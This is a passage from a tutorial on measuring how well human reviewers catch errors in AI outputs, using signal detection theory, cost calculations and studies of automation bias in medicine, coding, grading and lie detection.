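In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully an AI assistant had supposedly verified them. False alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The researchers concluded that the accounts made the models more suspicious but no worse at detecting errors.

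The shift towards rejection is clear, but the d′ figures are less reliable. The models caught at least about 99% of the wrong recommendations throughout, so d′ depends heavily on the correction. With ten times as many cases, the same perfect hit rate would have given a d′ of about 3.3 instead of 2.68.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

The formulas rely on the standard assumption of bell curves of equal width. One pair of rates can't test this, because some combination of d′ and c will fit any pair exactly. The assumption could easily be wrong for AI outputs. Unsafe ones range from blatant to barely detectable, so they may vary more in how bad they look than safe ones do.

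Confidence ratings provide a test. Suppose that before training the reviewer had rated every case from 1 (surely safe) to 4 (surely unsafe), with these results:

| Rating | Unsafe cases | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4, surely unsafe | 39 | 2 |
| 3, probably unsafe | 21 | 8 |
| 2, probably safe | 18 | 20 |
| 1, surely safe | 22 | 70 |

Her ratings of 3 and 4 are objections, which gives the same 60% hits and 10% false alarms as before. Counting only the 4s as objections shows how she would have done with a stricter threshold: 39% hits and 2% false alarms. Counting the 2s, 3s and 4s gives 78% and 30%. A graph of these pairs, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, traces her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the combinations of hits and false alarms she could reach by moving her threshold.

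d′ falls from 1.77 at the strictest threshold to 1.53 and then 1.30 at the looser two. It would be about the same at all three if the two bell curves had equal widths. A reviewer like this who only became more willing to object would therefore seem to have become worse at telling cases apart.

A graph of z(H) against z(F) gives a measure that allows for unequal widths. When both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation for safe cases divided by the one for unsafe cases. Her slope is about 0.69, so her impressions of unsafe cases spread about 1.5 times as widely. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formula for the area under the ROC curve:

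area = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The intercept here is 1.13, which gives an area of 0.82. Shown one safe and one unsafe case together, she would pick out the unsafe one about 82% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The equal-width formula, Φ(d′/√2), would have given 0.86, so her single pair of rates slightly overstated her performance.

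Ratings help only if reviewers use the whole scale and their confidence reflects the evidence. One model that Chen and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Ratings that vary so little would add almost nothing to the curve.

A test builder could avoid thresholds by showing reviewers pairs of cases and asking which one is unsafe. This measures discrimination well, but it doesn't measure the criterion that reviewers need when they judge one case at a time.

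### What happens when unsafe cases are rare

Half the cases in the test were unsafe. Suppose only 1% are unsafe in live work and the reviewer's two error rates stay the same. In practice, people often miss a larger share of unsafe cases when those cases are rare. Among 10,000 live cases, 100 would be unsafe and 9,900 safe.

| | Unsafe cases caught | Unsafe cases missed | False alarms | Predictive value |
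|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 990 | 5.7% |
| After Course A | 80 | 20 | 2,475 | 3.1% |
| After Course B | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |

Predictive value is the share of her objections that are correct. It equals pH / [pH + (1 − p)F], where p is the prevalence. On the balanced test before training, 60 of her 70 objections (86%) were correct. With the same two rates in live work, fewer than 6% of her objections are correct, because safe cases are much more common there.

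Predictive value is a poor target on its own. If the reviewer raised her threshold until she rejected only 1% of safe cases, predictive value would rise to about 18%, but she would catch only 21 of the 100 unsafe cases.

Course A produces 20 more catches and 1,485 more false alarms, or about 74 false alarms per extra catch. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 74 false alarms. On the balanced test, the 20 extra catches came with only 15 extra false alarms, so the course would have seemed worthwhile even if a miss did slightly less harm than a false alarm.

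The mix of cases matters just as much when reading other people's results. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed accounts in their study would be worth using once a missed error was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure assumes half the recommendations are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, a missed error would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad.

The expected cost of a policy is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs one unit, the costs for 10,000 cases are:

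| | A miss costs 20 units | A miss costs 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,790 | 8,990 |
| After Course A | 2,875 | 6,475 |
| After Course B | 1,390 | 4,990 |

Course A makes the result worse in the first column and better in the second. Course B gives the best result of the three in both columns. People rarely agree on how bad a miss is, but the team only has to decide whether it is worse than 74 false alarms. If a miss erases a customer database and a false alarm causes a two-minute delay, the miss is probably much worse than 74 false alarms. A miss that lets through a mildly misleading sentence is probably not as bad as 74 false alarms.

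The sum gives every false alarm the same weight. If 2,475 false alarms wore people out so that they began to ignore objections, Course A would be a worse choice than it appears in the table.

### Finding the cheapest criterion

The best threshold follows from the prevalence and the two costs. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a case has probability q of being unsafe. Accepting it has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and objecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). She should object when accepting would cost more, which happens when

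q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the case is unsafe. Before she reads the case, those odds are p / (1 − p), or 1 to 99 at 1% prevalence. Reading it multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier her impression would be if the case were unsafe than if it were safe. She should therefore object when the likelihood ratio is greater than

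β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at her threshold equals c × d′. The cheapest criterion is therefore

c = ln(β) / d′

At 1% prevalence, if a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, β is about 0.5. The best c is then −0.46 for the untrained reviewer and −0.33 after Course B. If a miss is only as bad as 20 false alarms, the best values are 1.04 and 0.75. If the two errors are equally bad, the untrained reviewer's best c is about 3, and she would let through almost 99% of the unsafe cases.

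A team should therefore review the threshold after any training that improves discrimination. Suppose the reviewer has taken Course B and a miss costs 200 units. Lowering her criterion from 0.22 to −0.33 would raise her catches from 80 to 92 and her false alarms from 990 to about 2,300, but cut the total cost from 4,990 to about 3,940. If a miss costs 20 units, she should object less often. She would then catch 62 unsafe cases, about as many as before training, with only about 345 false alarms.

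The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a reviewer's criterion how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for that criterion to be right. At 1% prevalence, the untrained reviewer's criterion is right if a miss is about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. After Course A, hers is right if a miss is about 112 times as bad. If nobody on the team thinks a miss is nearly as bad as the reviewer's behaviour implies, someone should tell her so before paying for a course.

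Reviewers also need to know how serious each kind of error is before they take a test, or their criterion may have little to do with the job. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that its participants, who were not medical experts, may have weighted both kinds of AI error equally, which physicians usually don't do.

### How much of the difference could be chance

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 unsafe cases has the same hit rate as one who catches 80 of 100, but the shorter test gives a much less precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% for 16 in 20, and from about 71% to 87% for 80 in 100. Intervals calculated this way capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. These figures use Wilson's method, which works better with small samples than the usual textbook formula. Only the unsafe cases count towards the hit rate, so a realistic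 test, which contains few of them, has to be long.

Uncertainty in both rates carries over to d′ and c. An approximate formula for the variance of z(H), which is its squared standard error, is

H(1 − H) / (n × height²)

where n is the number of unsafe cases and "height" is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H). The same formula gives the variance of z(F) from the safe cases. The variance of d′ is the sum of the two, and the variance of c is a quarter of that sum.

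For the invented reviewer, the results are less decisive than the table of d′ and c made them look:

| Change from before training | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| c after Course A | −0.60 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
| d′ after Course A | −0.02 | −0.59 to 0.55 |
| d′ after Course B | 0.59 | −0.02 to 1.19 |

Two tests of 200 cases are enough to show that Course A made her more willing to object. They don't rule out that Course A moderately improved or worsened her discrimination, and they fall just short of showing that Course B improved it. A team that wants to compare the courses needs results from more than one person.

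### Combining reviewers and cases

Adding up all reviewers' hits and false alarms gives larger numbers to work with, but it distorts d′ when reviewers have different thresholds. Ben, who objected readily in the earlier comparison with Ana, caught 98% of unsafe cases and rejected 50% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 2.05. Suppose that his cautious colleague Cara catches 50% of unsafe cases and rejects 2% of safe ones, so her d′ is also 2.05. If they judge equal numbers of cases, their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, and the pooled d′ is only 1.29, which understates how well each of them tells unsafe cases from safe ones.

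Pooling people's answers is sometimes unavoidable. Nartker and colleagues could surprise each person only once, so they combined everyone's answers as if they came from one "super subject", which requires extra assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling answers only from people with similar criteria and discrimination.

Calculating d′ for each reviewer and then averaging solves this problem but doesn't account for differences between cases. If 20 reviewers judge the same 200 cases, they produce 4,000 judgements about only 200 cases. One harmless deletion command that every reviewer flags adds 20 false alarms. The same problem arises in lie detection research because speakers differ. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) point out that some people seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, and that a few poor liars may explain why judges do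 better than chance. An analysis that ignores such differences will make its results look more precise than they are.

A mixed probit model deals with reviewers and cases together. It uses every single judgement and estimates the probability that a particular reviewer objects to a particular case:

probability of objecting = Φ(α + β × unsafe + reviewer's adjustments + case's adjustment)

The variable "unsafe" is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a safe one, and β here is a coefficient unrelated to the β in the cost formula. For a typical reviewer and case, α is z(F), β is d′, and c is −(α + β/2). With the invented reviewer's figures, α is −1.28 and β is 1.53, so c is 0.51, as before.

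The model gives each reviewer one adjustment for readiness to object and another for discrimination, and it gives each case an adjustment for how alarming it looks to everyone. It estimates how much these adjustments vary and pulls the estimates for reviewers with few cases towards the average. A reviewer's perfect score therefore no longer needs a special correction.

Training adds two more terms, γ for the change in α and δ for the change in β. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) shows that d′ then changes by δ and c changes by −γ − δ/2. For Course A, γ is 0.61 and δ is −0.02. For Course B, γ is 0 and δ is 0.59. A trial with sham training tests whether δ is larger for the real course than for the sham one.

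The model can't make up for a shortage of cases. Zloteanu and Vuorre demonstrated the model on artificial data based on a real trial of lie-detection training, with 106 people judging 40 videos each. After 4,240 judgements, the estimate of average d′ was close to 0, but the 95% interval ran from −0.35 to 0.38. They attribute the interval's width to differences between judges. With so few videos, though, the number of videos probably matters more, and filming extra speakers would have narrowed the interval more than hiring extra judges.

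Samara recommends simulating a study before running it. A team picks plausible values for d′, c and the differences between reviewers, generates artificial results, fits the model and checks how wide the intervals are. If they are too wide, the team can add cases or reviewers before the test starts. Vuorre (2017), in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, explains step by step how to fit this kind of model.

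### What d′ assumes and what it leaves out

d′ depends on assumptions about bell curves that nobody can see, and the invented reviewer's ratings show that this can matter. On her actual ROC curve, lowering her threshold until false alarms rose to 25% would raise her hits to about 75%. After Course A she reached 80%, so the course may have improved her discrimination a little, although d′ barely changed.

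When the widths differ, the remedy is to collect ratings and use the area under the curve. The percentage of correct answers also relies on assumptions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that every measure based on a single pair of rates implies some theory of how people decide. Percentage correct also changes with the mix of cases, so Course A would raise it on the balanced test and lower it at 1% prevalence.

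The choice of measure often matters less than this suggests. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgements and found that percentage correct and d′ were almost perfectly correlated. This is reassuring for balanced tests, which are typical in lie detection, but less useful to a team whose training may change the criterion and whose live work contains few unsafe cases.

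Some conclusions hardly depend on the theory. Course B raised hits without raising false alarms, which a change of threshold alone can't do, whatever the shape of the curves. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, discrimination has improved.

Severity is harder to account for, because d′ counts every miss the same. Suppose 10 of the 100 unsafe cases are severe, such as an erased database, and the other 90 are minor. Before training, the reviewer catches 9 severe cases and 51 minor ones. After Course B, she catches 6 severe cases and 74 minor ones. Her hit rate still rises from 60% to 80%, and d′ still rises to 2.12. But if a severe miss counts as 1,000 units of harm and a minor one as 20, the total harm from her misses rises from 1,780 to 4,320.

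A team can use the same method to calculate a separate hit rate for each grade of severity, then give each grade its own cost in the expected-cost sum. The hit rate for severe cases is informative only if the test includes enough of them. With only 10, the confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for 9 catches and about 31% to 83% for 6, so an apparent decline from 9 to 6 could be chance. The test should therefore include more severe cases than live work would supply, and the cost calculation should weight each grade by how often it occurs in live work.

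## Measuring how reviewers perform before training

A baseline records how well people review before training, so that a team can tell whether reviewers need training and, later, whether it worked. It needs three measurements on similar cases: the reviewer alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combined score isn't enough because, if the two together get 80% of cases right, either might have got 90% right alone.

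### The reviewer, the AI and the pair

For the radiologists who check head scans, the reviewer-alone score comes from reading scans without the tool's result. The AI-alone score is how often the tool would be right if its result went straight into the report. The pair's score comes from radiologists who see both the scan and the tool's result, as they do at work. For people who judge flags, "AI alone" means acting on every flag and on nothing else. "Reviewer alone" means reading the same conversations without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. The reviewer-alone score is harder to define for coding agents, because a developer working alone would have to write the code, which is a different job from checking it.

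If the reviewer and the AI together get fewer cases right than the AI alone, the reviewer is spoiling more correct results than they are fixing wrong ones. If the two together do worse than the reviewer alone, seeing the AI's answer is making the reviewer less accurate, and teaching reviewers to read the evidence better may not fix that.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a trial that took all three measurements. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that tested only the model would have expected a large improvement, and one that tested only the physicians might have concluded that the model knew little. The scores grade the quality of the reasoning, so they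 don't measure miss or false-alarm rates.

Passing both comparisons still doesn't prove that a reviewer catches errors. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter on average, and people did best when they sent the model no messages. The researchers suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

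Suppose a person faces 100 questions with two options each, knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest. Alone, they get about 70 right. The model gets 75 right and is equally reliable on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the pair gets 40 right from the person's knowledge and 45 from the model, a total of 85. The pair outscores both the person and the model, although the person hasn't detected any of the model's errors on the 60 questions they couldn't answer. If a better model knew everything the person knew, the pair would do no better than the model alone.

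The pair's results therefore need to be split by whether the AI was right, which gives a hit rate for the AI's wrong results and a false-alarm rate for its correct ones.

### How the AI's answer can make a reviewer worse

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence. Anchoring means that an answer a person has seen pulls their later judgement towards it, even if they do check. Making reviewers look at the case may reduce automation bias, but an anchored reviewer has already looked, so the more obvious remedy is to have them form a view before they see the AI's.

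An AI's failure to mark a problem can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast-screening cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test. Hit rates alone also can't show whether the readers became worse at telling cancers from normal tissue or just more willing to call a scan clear.

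Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people were better than the AI, though, the pair usually did better than either alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

Sánchez describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

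| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures are split by whether the suggestion was right, so they approximate both error rates. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20% of the right ones, so on these figures, their objections were almost no evidence that a suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 18% of the right ones. The true hit rates may be somewhat higher, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category still counts as incorrect.

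The experiment compared radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done alone. Nobody's treatment depended on the readings, and AI tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

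### When a reliable AI starts to fail

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors notice an AI tool going wrong. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

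The accuracy of people assisted by the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging unaided.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest calling oversight successful if the person and AI together either beat the AI alone or at least match the unaided person. This standard seems too easy to meet, since either condition is enough. In the last block, the pair would count as successful for beating an AI that was wrong every time, even though the participants would have done better without it.

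The unaided scores came from half the participants, who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Judging first didn't protect them from the AI's influence, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right after seeing the AI's answer, while those who saw the answer from the start got 65% right. Participants who judged first gave up their own judgements too readily here, but one experiment can't settle whether delaying the AI's answer helps in other jobs.

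A loss of self-confidence may explain this. Among those who judged first, unaided accuracy held roughly steady across the four blocks, but confidence in those judgements dropped sooner than trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own hearing before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes, so a team can't count on its reviewers to say when a tool has got worse.

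The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the sound and its on-screen picture came from different recordings. Tiredness or the mismatch could have contributed to the fall. However, the participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answers were given the same recordings in the same order, and their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly. The AI's answers are therefore the more likely cause, at least in that group.

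The study reports accuracy but not miss or false-alarm rates, which can be partly calculated from the number of AI errors in each block. In the last block every AI result was wrong, so 58% accuracy means a hit rate of 58% and a miss rate of 42%. That block has no false-alarm rate because there were no correct results to reject. In the first block nine of the ten results were correct, and participants wrongly rejected between about 10% and 21% of these, depending on how many participants caught the single error.

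The middle blocks are harder to interpret. If half the AI's results are wrong, an accuracy of 70% could come from someone who rejects 40% of the wrong results and none of the right ones, or from someone who rejects 90% of the wrong results and half of the right ones. Schlicker and colleagues have published their data, so others could calculate both rejection rates.

Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people failed to correct. In the first block, the AI's only error was calling a normal heart abnormal. In the last block, it made five errors of that kind and also called five abnormal hearts normal. Participants may have found one kind of error harder to correct than the other.

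### Errors that are too harsh or too lenient

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested errors in each direction separately. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so working out the fair mark took only simple arithmetic. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for others, where it was 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

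| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label left harsh marks about 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark. The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise (interval from −0.63 to 0.41 points), but a joint analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

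The AI's harsh marks ended up slightly closer to fair than its lenient ones, so harsh AI marks were not the hardest for teachers to correct. The label changed how much of a harsh error remained compared with the same error from a colleague.

Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, but the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers may take harshness as a sign of competence. The teachers gave these ratings after their marks, so the ratings could be justifications for the marks rather than causes of them.

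Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have overruled a correct AI mark. It doesn't give a clear miss rate either, because it reports an average distance. An average of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers left the mark alone and half corrected it fully, or that everyone moved it halfway. A team that counted any change as an objection would get a miss rate of 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

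If reviewers see a monitor's danger scores, the baseline should include some scores that are too high, some that are too low, and enough correct ones to measure how often reviewers overrule a correct score.

### Code from an agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail in two, and made an error that the checks didn't detect in two. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

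People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with usable results. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures happened because people accepted the output without looking, which is the plainest form of automation bias. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it couldn't have exposed the error. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have. In 35 tasks, people produced evidence that could reveal the error, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

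The 39% includes only errors that people corrected. In four more tasks they recognised the error but failed to fix it, so the hit rate for detection alone is about 45%. People in those four cases needed help with fixing code, which a lesson on spotting errors wouldn't provide.

Results also varied widely by task. People fixed the silent error in 75% of the billing tasks but only 8% of the tasks that involved merging overlapping class times. With only six tasks, a slightly different selection could have made the average much higher or lower.

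The study gives a miss rate but no false-alarm rate. Participants also handled 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, and counting how often they objected to it would have provided the false-alarm rate.

### Answers from a language model

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to check. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

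GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people who checked it were right on 74%, or 73% if they had its research questions, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similar result. The model alone scored 75%, and people who could chat with it scored 69%.

People's own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In their written explanations, people often treated their failure to find evidence against the AI's answer as a reason to accept it.

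Bias may be only part of the explanation. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help people tell them apart a little. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even someone searching with an open mind can fail to find the answer if they don't know which legal exception matters.

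The experiment reports accuracy and confidence but not the miss rate or the false alarm rate. Accuracy is almost useless here as a measure of how well people checked GPT-4's answers, of which 36 were right and 12 were wrong. Three hypothetical reviewers show how people who check differently could get the same accuracy score.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught, of 12 | Right answers rejected, of 36 | Final answers correct, of 48 |
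|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 36 (75%) |
| Objects to some answers | 6 | 6 | 36 (75%) |
| Objects to half the answers | 12 | 12 | 36 (75%) |

The reviewer who accepts everything catches no errors, while the one who objects to half the answers catches every error but raises 12 false alarms. This difference would matter a great deal if a wrong answer could injure a patient and a false alarm led only to a second opinion.

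The experiment also doesn't include people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. It shows that checking didn't improve on the model, but it can't show how much better people might have searched if they hadn't seen its answer.

### Accusations from an AI

A monitor's flag on a person's messages is in effect an accusation, and people may treat an accusation differently from a diagnosis or a piece of code. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied this with lie detection in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Their 373 participants each read ten accounts of events such as a car accident, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a score from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from surely deceptive to surely truthful. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

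The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | AI alone | People who saw its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People made the accurate detector's judgements considerably worse and didn't significantly improve the inaccurate detector's. The study had no group without AI scores, but Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which untrained people did no better than chance at spotting lies. People guided by the accurate detector therefore probably did better than they would have alone, though still much worse than the detector itself.

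They were especially reluctant to accept accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate detector's "deceptive" scores about 17 points towards truthful, but its "truthful" scores only about 3 points towards deceptive. They also moved further from a score when the detector was more confident. Some of this second effect comes from the measure itself, because a person who ignored the detector and stayed near the middle of the scale would be furthest from its most extreme scores. The difference between accusations and clearances is harder to attribute to the measure. To explain it, Loconte and colleagues point to people's usual assumption that others are honest, and to the social cost of calling someone a liar.

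However, reluctance to accuse can't by itself explain the fall in AUC. If everyone had moved every score the same distance towards truthful, the accounts would have stayed in the same order of suspicion and the AUC would still have been 0.90, so people must also have changed the order. Some of the fall may come from pooling people who used the scale in different ways.

AUC measures discrimination across all thresholds, so it doesn't show the criterion or either error rate. People who soften accusations will probably clear more liars and accuse fewer honest people, but an AUC of 0.76 doesn't show how many of each. A company that bans users based on such judgements would need both numbers.

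### Running the baseline

A test's result can depend on which AI errors it includes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern about patients, with and without AI predictions of an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. A concern rating isn't a decision to call for help, so these figures don't measure the rate of misses or false alarms. But they support the researchers' advice to test people with good, mediocre and poor AI results, because a test that used only good ones would have made the tool look safe.

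There may be too few real errors to measure how well reviewers perform before training. A tool that is right 96% of the time makes only about eight errors in 200 cases, so the test builder may have to add known errors.

Reviewers' performance without the AI should be measured on cases where they haven't seen its answer, preferably in a separate session. Asking them to judge each case before revealing the AI's answer measures their performance with and without the AI in one session. But participants in the heart-sound study lost confidence in their unaided judgements as the session went on, so the AI's earlier answers may affect how people approach the next case. If the same cases have to appear in both sessions, a long gap gives people time to forget them, and half the reviewers should start with the AI and half without.

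People also need time to get used to the task. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, though all they did in between was look at their results. Giving reviewers practice tasks before measuring the baseline would make a team less likely to credit such a rise to its training.

Even a careful baseline can go out of date. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres, who performed some colonoscopies without AI both before and after the centres introduced it. The share of these unaided examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or the time of year could account for some of the fall. But if the doctors had lost some skill, a reviewer-alone score from before the tool arrived would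 overstate how well they could perform when the tool failed.

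## Teaching reviewers which cues to look for

Some reviewers miss unsafe cases because they don't know what to look for. Cue-based training teaches them which observable features, or cues, suggest a case is unsafe and how much weight to give each one. For example, people who check AI answers to health questions might learn to notice when an answer gives an exact dose without asking about the patient's other medicines.

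Whether teaching reviewers a cue helps depends on how often the cue also appears in safe cases. If it often does, reviewers who learn it may simply object more often to both safe and unsafe cases.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. A reviewer has to infer whether an answer is unsafe from cues she can observe, such as a missing source or an exact dose. A cue's validity is how closely it correlates with the truth, and its weight is how much it influences her judgement. Training should match the weights to the validities, so that she relies most on the most informative cues.

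Researchers who built on Brunswik's idea turned it into an equation. A simplified version is

accuracy = predictability × matching × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the reviewer's judgements and the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Predictability is how well the best possible use of the cues would predict the truth. Matching is how closely her use of the cues follows the best one, and consistency is how steadily she applies her weights from case to case. (The full version adds a term for anything she picks up that isn't among the listed cues.)

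Suppose a reviewer's predictability is 0.4, matching is 0.9 and consistency is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 0.29. Teaching her to weight the cues perfectly would raise matching to 1, but accuracy would only reach 0.32. Better cues that raised predictability to 0.6 would increase accuracy to 0.43, even with matching still at 0.9. It is therefore worth finding out what limits reviewers' accuracy before paying for a course.

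*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested two explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. People might rely on the wrong cues, or liars and truth-tellers might behave so much alike that even the right cues are weak. The paper pooled earlier studies and compared the cues that made people seem deceptive with the cues that went with actual lying. The two sets correlated substantially, at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong cues and that the weakness of the cues explains most of their errors. They expect lie detection to improve more if interviewers can make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, perhaps by asking better questions, than if people are told which cues are valid.

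Gaube and colleagues make a similar division for AI, in which error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. A lesson on cues can improve only that ability.

Asking reviewers which cues they use is an unreliable way to learn how much weight they give each one. Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that people's intuitions about lying are more accurate than what they can explicitly say about it. A team can instead work out the weights from the baseline test. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 25% of the safe answers that cite no source but only 5% of those that cite one, a missing source probably sways her a good deal, even if she says otherwise.

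### Finding cues and testing them

Experts start with cases whose correct answers are already known, compare the unsafe ones with the safe ones, and list features that seem to differ. They have to describe each candidate cue precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a case has it, so "cites no source" would work but "sounds a bit off" is too vague.

The next step is to count how often each cue occurs in both unsafe and safe cases. Incident investigators mostly read about things that went wrong, so they can easily overlook the safe cases. For example, deletion commands may precede every erased database but still be a weak cue because many of them are harmless.

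The count should use different cases from those that suggested the cue. Anyone who looks at enough features of one set of cases will find some that separate safe cases from unsafe ones by luck. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) argues that this has happened throughout research on lying. In a typical experiment, the best combination of cues sorts lies from truths correctly about 68% of the time, yet no single cue has had a strong and consistent effect across experiments. A 1981 review put the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths at 2.26 standard deviations, while a much larger 2003 review put it at 0.21. Levine recommends finding cues in one set of data and testing them in another before publishing. A team that writes its own lessons can do the same by splitting its labelled cases in half.

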